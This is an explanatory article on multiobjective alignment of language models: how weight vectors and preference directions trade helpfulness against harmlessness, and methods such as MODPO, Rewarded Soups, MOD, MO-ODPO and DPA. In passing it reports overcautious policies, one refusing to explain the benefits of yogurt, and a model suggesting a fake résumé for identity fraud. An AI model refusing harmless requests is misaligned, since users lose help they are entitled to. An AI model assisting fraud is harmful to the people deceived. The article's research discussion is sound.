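# Scalar Weights and Preference Directions in Multiobjective Alignment

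## What does it mean to encode a preference between competing objectives?

Multiobjective alignment is the training of a language model toward several goals at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. These goals often conflict. For example, a fuller answer to a dangerous question is more helpful but less harmless. Training therefore requires a numerical way to specify how to trade one goal against the other. One option is a weight vector, a list of non-negative numbers that sum to 1 and set how much each goal counts, such as 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness. Another is a preference direction, which specifies the balance the result should have. Researchers disagree about which represents human preferences better, partly because different papers use the word "direction" for different things.

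### From human judgments to a list of scores

The usual way to fit a language model to human wishes is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, set it out in the form that most of this literature shares. A model that has already learned from example answers writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. From many such comparisons developers fit a reward model, a second network that gives any response a score. The fit relies on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption from 1952 about how scores relate to choices:

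$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, and $r$ is the score. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 2 points higher wins about 88%.

The developers then train the language model to earn high scores. In this setting the model goes by the name of policy, which means the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Training maximizes the average score minus a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy departs from the starting model:

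$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)} \right]$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to where it began, while a smaller one lets it change more to raise the score. Zhou and colleagues call the penalty crucial because it keeps the responses varied and stops the policy from raising the score while the text gets worse. A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model.

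A response can be better on one objective and worse on another. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives the example of two responses to a question about how to become a serial killer. One is more helpful because it follows the request more completely and is better structured, while the other is less harmful. An annotator who can only mark the better response has to decide how to trade helpfulness against harmlessness, and the data don't record how they decided. *Safe RLHF* therefore asks annotators to rank the responses separately on each objective. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a similar separation. Crowdworkers compare responses for helpfulness in one dataset, and for the harmlessness dataset they write prompts likely to draw harmful answers from the model.

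Collecting separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness does not remove the conflict between them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports policies that over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness, which greatly limited their use. Part of the cause was that the harmlessness data showed models what to avoid but not what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request would look like. Raising the share of helpfulness prompts in training partly fixed the problem, and that share acts as an implicit weight. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) shows the same tension in a cleaner comparison. A model trained only on the harmlessness reward gets the best harmlessness score but loses a good deal of helpfulness.

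Developers train one reward model per objective, and each response gets a reward vector, the list of its scores on all objectives. One benefit is that separate scores give developers more information than a single total. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has smashed a vase. Its designers can learn from a single score only that swerving would have lowered the total by 3.451. If the scores are separate, they can learn that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the risk of bumping into the family dog by half a percentage point. They can then decide whether the robot misjudged that risk or gave it the wrong weight.

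One can measure how much two objectives conflict. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) took responses from a model that had not been optimized for helpfulness or harmlessness and counted how often a reward model for each ranked two responses in the same order. On two dialogue datasets, the reward models agreed on only 26% of pairs, whereas unrelated scores would agree on half. For summaries of Reddit posts, scores for summary quality and faithfulness to the post agreed on about 44% of pairs, which is nearly unrelated, and the trade-off between them was slight. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) poses the research question of when one model can satisfy two objectives jointly and when somebody has to choose between them.

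In practice, an objective is whatever its reward model measures. Lee and colleagues found that policies set to put most weight on harmlessness refused to explain the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model used in training scored those refusals highly, but another harmlessness model not used in training penalized them. A policy can therefore balance two reward scores perfectly and still poorly balance the qualities those scores are meant to measure.

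### Three responses and the vocabulary for comparing them

Suppose a user asks a question that carries some risk, and the model can answer in full (A), give a hedged partial answer (B), or refuse (C). Two reward models score each response from 0 to 1. The scores are invented, and the three responses will serve as the running example.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Shortfall from the best score on each |
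|---|---|---|---|
| A, full answer | 1 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| B, partial answer | 0.4 | 0.4 | (0.6, 0.6) |
| C, refusal | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |

Real models do produce such a range. Lee and colleagues asked one of their models which animals a person can hunt for fun. With all weight on helpfulness, it listed game from rabbits to moose. With equal weights, it gave a list and added advice about local laws and licences. With all weight on harmlessness, it apologized and declined to answer. A middle response may score as poorly as B or much better, depending on the prompt and the reward models, and much of the later argument depends on which is the case.

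One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. B dominates a response with scores (0.3, 0.4), which ties with it on harmlessness and is worse on helpfulness. None of A, B and C dominates another, because switching between any two of them improves one score and lowers the other. An option that no available option dominates is Pareto optimal, and the reward vectors of all Pareto optimal options form the Pareto front. Here the front consists of (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1). Pareto optimality rules out dominated options but doesn't determine which of the remaining options to choose.

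The ideal point combines the best attainable score on every objective, which gives (1, 1) in the example. No response in the example reaches it, and usually no response can. The shortfall, listed in the last column of the table, is the distance between a score and the best value for that objective.

The shape of the front matters as well. Draw a straight line from A to C; its midpoint is (0.5, 0.5). B lies below that midpoint, on the side away from the ideal point, so the front dents inward there, and such a dent is a concave region. Had B scored (0.6, 0.6), it would have stood out beyond the line, and the front would have been convex, bulging outward toward the ideal point. (Mathematicians sometimes use these two words the other way round for the same picture, so it pays to check which way the bulge goes.)

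These terms apply both to single responses and to policies, which researchers judge by their average reward vector, and the results can differ. A policy that returns A half the time and C half the time averages (0.5, 0.5), which dominates B even though neither A nor C does. Hayes and colleagues use the example of a commuter to show when the average matters. If her employer is flexible about hours, a late arrival one day and an early one the next cancel out, so she can plan by the average. If she pays a fine for each late arrival, she needs to be on time for every journey. Someone who asks a chatbot one question is closer to the second case, because they receive either A or C, not the average of the two.

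Researchers often use hypervolume to compare whole sets of solutions. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as the volume of the objective space that a front dominates, bounded by a reference point. With two objectives, it is the total area covered by the rectangles that extend from the reference point to each solution, with overlaps counted once. If the reference point is (0, 0), A and C cover no area because their rectangles have either no width or no height, while B covers 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Lee and colleagues place the reference point a tenth of the score range below the lowest score on each objective, which is (−0.1, −0.1) in the example. A and C then cover 0.21 together, and adding B raises the area to 0.37.

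A larger hypervolume means better solutions, wider coverage or both. As the two calculations above show, it depends heavily on the reference point. It also depends on the scale of the scores, so values from different papers can rarely be compared. Hypervolume can't show whether a model follows a user's preference, because it ignores which request produced which solution. A model that returned the refusal whenever a user asked for helpfulness, and the full answer whenever a user asked for safety, would get the same hypervolume as one that did the reverse.

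### What the dispute is about

A user who wants helpfulness and harmlessness "equally" could mean two things, which lead to opposite choices. If "equally" means equal weights, a gain of 0.1 on one objective makes up for a loss of 0.1 on the other. The extremes, A and C, are then better than B, because they each total 1 and B totals 0.8. If "equally" means balance, the two scores should be equal, and only B meets that condition.

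In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) favor balance. They hold that reducing the reward vector to a weighted sum misrepresents human preferences, so they represent a preference as a ray in reward space that starts at the ideal point. The outcome should lie near this ray. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) defended weighted sums in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, arguing that trying all possible combinations covers a significant part of the Pareto front.

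Wang and colleagues also say that they encode preferences as directions. Their direction is a vector of length 1, such as (0.8, −0.6) for a user who wants helpful answers and dislikes long ones, and the method multiplies it with the reward vector to get one score. That is why Gu and colleagues, who favour directions, list this work among the methods that reduce a preference to a scalar. Any comparison of directions with weights therefore needs to specify whether a direction is something to multiply rewards by or a line that the outcome should lie near.

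"Preference vector" also has several meanings. Zhou and colleagues and Lee and colleagues use it for an ordinary weight vector. In *One Model for All* (2026), it is the target that training pushes the reward vector to match, with the error measured by the squared difference between the two. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) uses one preference vector for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Each has its own scaling coefficient, and these coefficients, rather than the vectors, encode the user's balance between the two objectives. From here on, the terms "weight vector", "unit-vector preference" and "preference ray" distinguish the main encodings.

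Critics of weights also tend to run three separate complaints together. The first is that no choice of weights leads to a certain trade-off, such as B. The second is that weights can reach the trade-off, but a user who asks for 70/30 gets something else. The third is that no short list of numbers, whether weights or a direction, captures what people value. Evidence for one of these complaints is not evidence for the others.

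### One person's trade-off and many people's disagreement

Equal weights can describe a single person who cares equally about helpfulness and harmlessness, or a population in which half the people care only about helpfulness and half only about harmlessness. B may suit the single person quite well. In the divided population, B gives everyone 0.4 of the only thing they care about, while a model that offered A to the first group and C to the second would give everyone 1.

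Ordinary RLHF handles the second situation badly. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) points out that most methods assume one underlying reward function and so treat disagreement among annotators as noise. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists other sources of disagreement: an ambiguous text, a different reading of it, or a real difference in values. Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with three users, two of whom favour one response while the third, whose taste in length differs, favours another. A single reward model learns the majority's ranking and does not reflect the third user's preference. They connect this with the Condorcet paradox of voting theory. The connection is a stretch, because that paradox concerns majority preferences that form a cycle and the majority here is consistent, but their criticism holds without it.

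Hayes and colleagues reject treating objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness as parties to a negotiation: "Objectives are not agents." Voting rules and equilibria exist to reconcile the interests of different individuals, and they are not guaranteed to find the trade-off that one individual would want between her own goals. A decision-maker who cares about several people can, however, legitimately treat each person's satisfaction as an objective. Every definition above then applies, with users in place of helpfulness and harmlessness, but the weights now fix how much each person counts, and no user can settle that by reporting her own preferences.

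*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the question of how a model should respond to disagreement from the question of whose judgments define success. Someone has to decide whose preference to encode before using a weight vector or a ray to express it.

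## What does a set of weights tell a model to do?

A weight vector reduces the reward vector of a response to one number, and training then raises that number. The reduction goes by the name of linear scalarization: multiply each reward by its weight and add the products. With helpfulness as objective 1 and harmlessness as objective 2, the score of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$s_w(x,y) = w_1\, r_1(x,y) + w_2\, r_2(x,y), \qquad w_1, w_2 \ge 0, \quad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

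Once developers combine the rewards into a single score, they can run the ordinary RLHF pipeline on it. Zhou and colleagues report that most multiobjective pipelines do this.

### Lines of equal score

If we plot helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical one, responses with the same weighted score lie on a straight line with slope $-w_1/w_2$. Boyd and Lall draw the same picture in *Multi-objective least-squares*, a set of Stanford course slides, for two costs that an engineer wants to minimize. With rewards, we find the best response by sliding the line toward the ideal point until it touches only the last available response.

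In the running example, equal weights give a line with slope −1. The full answer (A) and the refusal (C) both score 0.5, so they lie on the same line, although they represent opposite trade-offs. The partial answer (B) scores 0.4 and lies below that line.

Ties like the one between A and C are rare. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) proves that for almost every weight vector, all the optimal options share the same reward vector. In this example, A and C tie only at (0.5, 0.5). A wins if the weight on helpfulness is 0.51, and C wins if it is 0.49. B never wins, which the same paper notes can happen to some points on a Pareto front.

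Raising a weight does come with one guarantee. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) proves that with two objectives, giving one of them more weight never makes it worse at the optimum. To see why, let $r$ be the best reward vector for weights $w$, and $r'$ the best for weights $w'$. Then $w \cdot r \ge w \cdot r'$ and $w' \cdot r' \ge w' \cdot r$, and adding the two inequalities gives

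$$(w - w') \cdot (r - r') \ge 0$$

If $w$ puts more weight on helpfulness than $w'$, it puts that much less on harmlessness, so helpfulness minus harmlessness can't be lower in $r$ than in $r'$. Since both vectors are Pareto optimal, helpfulness itself can't be lower either. This guarantees the direction of the change but not its size. In the example, raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.49 to 0.51 swaps a refusal for a full answer, and raising it further to 1 changes nothing.

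### What the KL penalty does to the optimum

Training with a KL penalty doesn't pick a single winner, because every departure from the starting model has a cost. The optimal policy has an exact formula, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives in a few steps. For a given prompt, training maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[\, s_w(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)} \right]$$

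Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into the minimization of

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[\, \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)} - \frac{s_w(y)}{\beta} \right]$$

Now define a candidate policy

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{s_w(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. With this definition the bracket equals $\log(\pi(y)/\pi^*(y)) - \log Z$. The quantity to minimize is therefore the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z$. Training can't change $Z$, which depends only on the starting model, the scores and $\beta$. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The optimum is therefore $\pi^*$: take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply it by exp(weighted reward / $\beta$), and rescale.

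Suppose the starting model returns A, B and C equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1. At equal weights, A and C each get a factor of $e^5$, about 148, and B gets $e^4$, about 55. Dividing each by their total, 351, gives the first row below. The other rows follow the same way, with percentages rounded.

| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | A, full answer | B, partial answer | C, refusal | Average reward vector |
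|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 42% | 16% | 42% | (0.48, 0.48) |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 79% | 11% | 11% | (0.83, 0.15) |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 94% | 5% | 2% | (0.95, 0.04) |

Although the average in the first row is balanced, a user gets one of the two extreme responses about five times in six. The other two rows show how sharply the policy changes with the weights. With a uniform starting model, the odds of A against C are $\exp((w_1 - w_2)/\beta)$, which is 1 at equal weights, about 7 at (0.6, 0.4) and about 55 at (0.7, 0.3).

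All of these outcomes depend on $\beta$ and the starting model as well as the weights. If $\beta$ is 1 instead of 0.1, weights of (0.7, 0.3) give an average of (0.54, 0.40), because the penalty keeps the policy close to its uniform start. A model that starts out writing the partial answer 90% of the time and each extreme 5% of the time will still write the partial answer 77% of the time after training with equal weights and $\beta$ at 0.1. The penalty also weakens the monotonicity guarantee, since the argument above then shows only that average helpfulness minus average harmlessness doesn't fall when helpfulness gets more weight.

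### An exchange rate, not a share

The weights set how much of one objective the model should give up for another. At weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, one point of helpfulness counts as much as 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, points of harmlessness. A change that gains one point of helpfulness and loses two points of harmlessness therefore still raises the score. The number of such changes the model can find depends on the responses available to it and can't be determined from the weights alone. So a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness doesn't mean that 70% of the responses will be helpful, or that the model will reach 70% of the attainable helpfulness.

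In the example, getting averages in a ratio of roughly 70 to 30 requires weights of about (0.55, 0.45), which give (0.68, 0.29). Engineers have long known that evenly spaced weights do not always produce evenly spaced solutions. In MIT lecture slides, de Weck and Willcox list this first among the drawbacks of weighted sums.

Equal weights also don't specify a balanced outcome, which is the other sense of "equally". In one version of that sense, competing objectives of equal importance should reach about the same percentage of their ideal values, an idea that a problem description from a Fields Institute workshop calls "intuitively appealing". *The weighted sum method for multi-objective optimization* (Marler and Arora, 2010) examines how well weights work for someone who has to state preferences in advance, and finds fundamental deficiencies.

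The trade-off rate between objectives is also the same at every score. A drop in harmlessness from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the weighted sum exactly as much as a drop from 0.1 to 0, although many people would find the second far more serious. *Ratings and rankings* (2011), a paper on composite indices, describes linear aggregation as "fully compensatory", meaning that enough of one quality can make up for any shortage of another. It advises index makers not to present nominal weights as measures of importance.

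An exchange rate also depends on the units on both sides. *OptArgus* (2026) describes a system for detecting errors in optimization models written by language models, and its catalogue of errors includes misread weights. If a company measures cost in money and emissions in tons, weights of 1 and 1 can make one objective dominate the other. The catalogue also warns against confusing weights that express importance with coefficients that convert units.

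Reward scores have no visible units, so the problem is easier to miss. If we double every harmlessness score in the running example and keep the weights equal, A scores 0.5, B scores 0.6 and C scores 1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimal policy then refuses about 98% of the time, up from 42%, even though the preferences and responses are the same. Adding a constant to every score has no effect, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are rescaled.

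Reward models fitted to human comparisons still have this problem. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a larger score gap between two responses means only that annotators agreed more often about which was better. If annotators agree more about the relative harmlessness of two responses than about their relative helpfulness, equal weights count harmlessness more heavily for that pair. Developers can rescale each objective's scores to a common range, such as 0 to 1, but the result depends on which responses set the ends of the range. A single extreme score can squeeze the others together, which reduces that objective's influence on comparisons among them.

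### Where the weights enter

The formula for the optimum doesn't specify how to build a model that follows it, and researchers have inserted the weights at several stages. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) compares methods by how many language models each requires training. The table applies this comparison to a developer who wants to offer 11 weight settings for two objectives, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1.

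| Method | Where the weights enter | Models to train for 11 settings |
|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | In the reward, before training | 11 |
| MODPO | In the loss on preference data | 11 |
| Rewarded Soups | In an average of model parameters | 2 |
| MOD | In the choice of each next token | 2 |
| MO-ODPO | In the prompt | 1 |

**MORLHF** (multiobjective RLHF) is the direct approach. Developers fix a weight vector, combine the reward models into one score, run RLHF, and repeat for the next weight vector. Varying the weights in steps of 0.1 takes 11 runs for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. A coarser grid is risky because small changes in the weights can produce large changes in the solution (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, *Rewarded soups*, 2023). The running example has such a jump between (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4).

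**MODPO**, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, also trains one model per weight vector but does without reinforcement learning. It uses the formula for the optimum in reverse. If a policy is optimal for the weighted reward, then the weighted reward of a response equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{start}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Take a dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful of two responses, $y^+$ over $y^-$. Solving for the helpfulness reward and putting it into the Bradley–Terry model gives the training loss

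$$-\log \sigma\!\left( \frac{1}{w_1}\Big[\, \Delta - w_2\big(r_2(y^+) - r_2(y^-)\big) \Big] \right)$$

$$\Delta = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y^-)}$$

Here $\Delta$ measures how far training has moved the policy toward the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The other term is a margin, which comes from a harmlessness reward model that developers train once and reuse for every weight vector. At the optimum, $\Delta$ equals the chosen response's weighted score minus the rejected response's. Suppose annotators prefer A to B for helpfulness, and A scores 1 point higher than B on helpfulness but 0.8 points lower on harmlessness. At equal weights, $\Delta$ should be 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so training favors A, though less than helpfulness alone would. With weights of 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.7 on harmlessness, $\Delta$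 should be 0.3 − 0.56 = −0.26, so training moves the policy toward B, even though annotators rejected it.

Zhou and colleagues found that MODPO matched or beat MORLHF in tests on safety and on long answers to questions, with a third of the computation. But Gupta and colleagues cite later experiments in which MODPO had limited success in aligning different objectives.

**Rewarded Soups** takes the weights out of training. Developers train one specialist model per objective, all from the same starting model. They then average the parameters, the numbers inside the networks, in proportions $\lambda$:

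$$\theta = \lambda_1 \theta_1 + \lambda_2 \theta_2$$

A neural network is not a linear function of its parameters, so there is no obvious reason why averaging the specialists' parameters should work. Rame and colleagues rely on an empirical regularity called linear mode connectivity. In their version, the averaged model scores at least as high on each reward as the same average of the specialists' scores. They link this to the specialists' shared, pre-trained starting point and note that it fails for networks trained from scratch.

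Rewarded Soups tested weight interpolation by fine-tuning LLaMA-7b, an early open model, to summarize texts, with one reward model for completeness and another for factual accuracy. Two training runs produced a front close to the one that MORLHF needed many runs to produce. Measured by the area between the front and an ideal point, where lower is better, MORLHF was slightly ahead on news articles (0.340 against 0.367) and the soups were slightly ahead on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186).

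Rame and colleagues prove that if the averaged models cover the whole Pareto front, then for every set of weights $w$ there are optimal proportions $\lambda$, though these need not equal $w$. They suggest either setting $\lambda = w$ or choosing $\lambda$ by testing on held-out examples.

**MOD**, or multi-objective decoding, combines what the specialists predict instead of what is inside them. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, start from the formula for the optimum. A specialist for objective $i$ gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{start}} \exp(r_i/\beta)$. Raise each specialist's probability to the power of its weight and multiply:

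$$\pi_1^{w_1}\, \pi_2^{w_2} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{start}} \exp\!\left(\frac{w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2}{\beta}\right)$$

The right-hand side is the optimal policy for the weighted reward. In the running example, the helpfulness specialist returns A, B and C with probabilities proportional to $e^{10}$, $e^4$ and 1, and the harmlessness specialist with probabilities proportional to 1, $e^4$ and $e^{10}$. With equal weights, the product is proportional to $e^5$, $e^4$ and $e^5$, which matches the first row of the earlier table. This required no further training.

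A language model has too many possible responses to check them all, so MOD applies the rule one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and picks the token with the highest product. This is an approximation, and MOD has to run all the specialists at once. On a dialogue task with three equally weighted objectives, MOD improved the overall reward by 12.8% over parameter averaging, but it balanced harmlessness and humor less well than the more compute-intensive MORLHF. Shi and colleagues also prove that under a KL penalty the optimal policy need not be among the parameter averages, which is a theoretical limitation of Rewarded Soups. Their rule also accepts negative weights, provided that all the weights sum to 1, so a user can push a score down.

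The weights don't have to come from a user. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a decoding method that estimates the worst-case weights for each block of text, to protect the worst-performing objective. In a test with up to ten values, rights and duties as objectives, it consistently achieved a better worst-case reward than uniform weights. Both methods did worse as the number of objectives grew. These weights balance scores and don't express anybody's preference.

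**MO-ODPO** trains one model to follow weights given in its prompt. At each step, Gupta and colleagues draw a random weight vector, add it as text to the start of the prompt (for example, helpfulness 0.8, harmlessness 0.2), and have the model generate two responses. The reward models score both responses without using the weights as input. The response with the higher weighted score is labeled as preferred, and the model learns from the pair through the DPO loss. After training on enough different weights, the model should respond to whatever weights a user supplies.

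On dialogue and summarization tasks with Google's PaLM 2 models, MO-ODPO produced a front that dominated those of all but one of the rival methods. The exception, which averaged the parameters of specialists trained with online DPO, scored higher on each single objective but offered worse compromises between them. When a separate language model judged the responses, MO-ODPO's also beat those of every rival.

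Other training choices still affected what a given weight did. When Gupta and colleagues drew mostly extreme weight vectors for the dialogue task, the model learned to be either helpful or harmless and could not balance the two. When they drew mostly balanced ones for the summarization task, the responses clustered around a single trade-off. The training method matters too. Two models were asked how to use a fake identity to get a job at a bank, with weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. The MO-ODPO model advised against it and listed the risks, while a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the same weights in its prompt suggested a fake résumé.

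Gupta and colleagues make the weights sum to 1 so that people can read them "as percentages". The percentages describe the makeup of the training score, not of the result, so this reading is natural but misleading. Gupta and colleagues conclude that weights in the prompt can guide outcomes but not guarantee them.

### The cost of building one weighting into a model

MORLHF and MODPO fix the weights before training ends, while the other three methods leave the choice until later. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the economist Gans (2026) analyzes what is lost by choosing early. He proves that if the objective is stable and the reward model measures it correctly, RLHF never makes the result worse than the starting model's, so choosing early loses nothing. Problems arise when users, contexts or rules call for different weights from those used in training.

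Gans's theorem compares two designs. One is a policy trained on weights $w$ with a KL penalty. The other keeps the starting model's full range of responses and selects the best one for the actual weights once they are known. If the actual weights may favor a different response than $w$ does, choosing later does strictly better on average whenever the KL penalty is small enough. Gans calls the loss from choosing early a "capability tax".

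In the running example, training on the wrong weights causes a large loss. A model trained on (0.7, 0.3) with $\beta$ at 0.1 earns average rewards of (0.95, 0.04), which are worth only 0.31 under the weights (0.3, 0.7). Under those same weights, the refusal is worth 0.70 and the untrained starting model averages 0.47, so training on the wrong weights is worse than not training. A stronger penalty reduces both the loss and the benefit of training. With $\beta$ at 1, the trained model scores 0.44 on the reversed weights and 0.50 on the weights it was trained on.

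Gans's idealized late chooser always finds the best response, so it would beat the trained model even if the weights never changed. This accounts for very little of the gap in the example, where a model trained on the correct weights averages 0.68 and the late chooser averages 0.70. Almost all of the remaining gap comes from training on the wrong weights. With a real language model, the late chooser would have to generate and score many responses, and the best possible response may not be among them. Training on fixed weights avoids this extra computation each time the model is used, and Gans presents the choice as a trade-off between flexibility and the computation needed to run the model.

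The result is a theorem, and Gans doesn't test it on language models, but Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments. They attribute the averaged specialists' weaker compromises to each specialist doing poorly on the reward it wasn't trained for. Training a single model across many weightings reduced this problem.

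## Is a preference written as a unit vector different from a set of weights?

Much of the discussion of "directions" in language-model alignment comes from Directional Preference Alignment (DPA), a method that Wang and colleagues published in February 2024. A DPA user states a preference as a unit vector, such as (0.8, −0.6) for helpfulness and verbosity. The vector works the same way as a set of weights. Its entries can be negative and its length can affect training, but neither property makes it a different kind of preference.

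### How Directional Preference Alignment works

RLHF for helpfulness tends to make models wordy, partly because human and AI judges sometimes prefer the longer of two equally good answers. Wang and colleagues cite one study that found that 77% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were verbose, and another in which repeated rounds of DPO made responses 2.5 times as long. Many users want answers that are both helpful and short.

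DPA starts with a reward model that predicts ten ratings for any response. Wang and colleagues built it by adding a layer to Mistral-7B, a small open language model. Five of the ratings come from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated 37,000 responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The other five come from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated four responses to each of 64,000 prompts for honesty, truthfulness, instruction-following, helpfulness and overall quality. Wang and colleagues rescaled all the ratings to a 0–100 scale and trained the model to predict them by minimizing the squared error, so it doesn't need the Bradley–Terry assumption about pairwise choices.

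The main experiment uses only half of the outputs. The helpfulness objective, $r_1$, is the average of four UltraFeedback ratings (all except overall quality), and the verbosity objective, $r_2$, is the HelpSteer rating. The score of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ for a user with preference $v$ is

$$R(x,v,y) = v_1\, r_1(x,y) + v_2\, r_2(x,y), \qquad v_1^2 + v_2^2 = 1$$

The model learns to raise this score through rejection sampling fine-tuning, a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning that Meta also used for Llama 2. A typical round has four steps:

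1. For each prompt, draw five random directions between (1, 0), which stands for helpfulness alone, and (0.71, −0.71), which penalizes a point of verbosity as much as it rewards a point of helpfulness.
2. Put each direction in the system prompt, the instruction that precedes the user's question, and generate 16 responses.
3. Compute $R$ for all 16, keep the response with the highest score and discard the other 15.
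4. Fine-tune the model to reproduce the kept responses when it receives the same prompt and direction.

No direction in this range rewards verbosity. Wang and colleagues considered such directions unnecessary because the helpfulness and verbosity rewards rise together, so training for helpfulness already makes answers longer.

Wang and colleagues ran four rounds, each taking about 60 GPU hours. Every round restarted from the same fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B and used a different half of the prompts from the round before, so that the model generating the responses had not been trained on those prompts. About 15% of the training data was original UltraFeedback responses, included to preserve the model's existing abilities. The first round needed a substitute for steps 1 and 2 because the starting model had not been trained on prompts containing preferences. They trained a separate model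 with SteerLM, an earlier method that puts target scores in the prompt, and used it to generate 80 responses per prompt for varied combinations of scores.

In one example of the intended effect, a DPO model summarized *Romeo and Juliet* in 869 characters, and the DPA model with the direction (0.8, −0.6) summarized it in 140.

### How well it worked

Wang and colleagues first tested DPA in ten directions on 2,000 held-out UltraFeedback prompts. They compared it with the starting model, a SteerLM model, and Zephyr-β, a DPO model built from the same starting point and dataset. From the first round on, DPA's front dominated all three, and each round's front dominated the one before.

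However, the same reward model selected the training data and graded these responses. The result therefore shows that DPA can raise its own reward model's scores across a range of preferences, but not that other judges would also rate the responses higher. AlpacaEval 2.0 provides a partly independent check, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with reference answers that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. DPA still beat SteerLM on this benchmark, but it was only competitive with DPO.

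Wang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo have different preferences, so fitting one closely doesn't guarantee good results with the other. Answer length may also contribute. AlpacaEval's judges favored longer answers, and version 2.0 adjusts for this. If the adjustment is incomplete, a model will lose some comparisons because it followed a request for brevity.

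In an appendix, Wang and colleagues added harmlessness as a third objective and trained a smaller model, Gemma-2B. They compared its responses with those of a DPO model on prompts from RewardBench, a collection of test sets, using a separate reward model as the judge. On the safety prompts, DPA won 66.7% of comparisons when given the direction (1, 0, 0), which has no harmlessness component, and 63.9% when given (0.71, 0, 0.71), which has the largest. These results give no sign that a larger harmlessness component made the model safer, but they are weak evidence because the differences are small and the judge gave a single overall score, not a score for harmlessness.

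In *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2025) later found that giving a model the desired direction isn't always the best way to get the desired response. They tested the released DPA model on directions between 10° and 45° away from pure helpfulness. For each requested direction, they generated five candidates from that direction and five from neighboring directions up to 30° away, then kept the candidate in each set that scored highest under the requested direction. On UltraFeedback prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the response from the neighboring directions won 55% of the time at 10° and 69% at 45°.

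Mao and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training on preferences far from the average. Five different prompts also produce more varied candidates than one prompt repeated five times. That may account for some of the gain, though it doesn't obviously explain why the gain grows with the angle.

### The direction is a set of weights

In DPA, the score $R$ measures how far a response's reward vector extends along the unit vector $v$. Training favors the response whose reward vector extends farthest, even if that vector points in a quite different direction from $v$. DPA therefore doesn't treat $v$ as pointing at the outcome the user wants.

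In the running example, let $v$ be (0.71, 0.71), which treats helpfulness and harmlessness equally. The partial answer (B) has rewards of (0.4, 0.4) and lies on the line from the origin along $v$, while the full answer (A), at (1, 0), is 45° away from it. DPA would still keep A, because A scores 0.71 and B scores 0.57. Methods based on preference rays, which favor outcomes near the line, would keep B.

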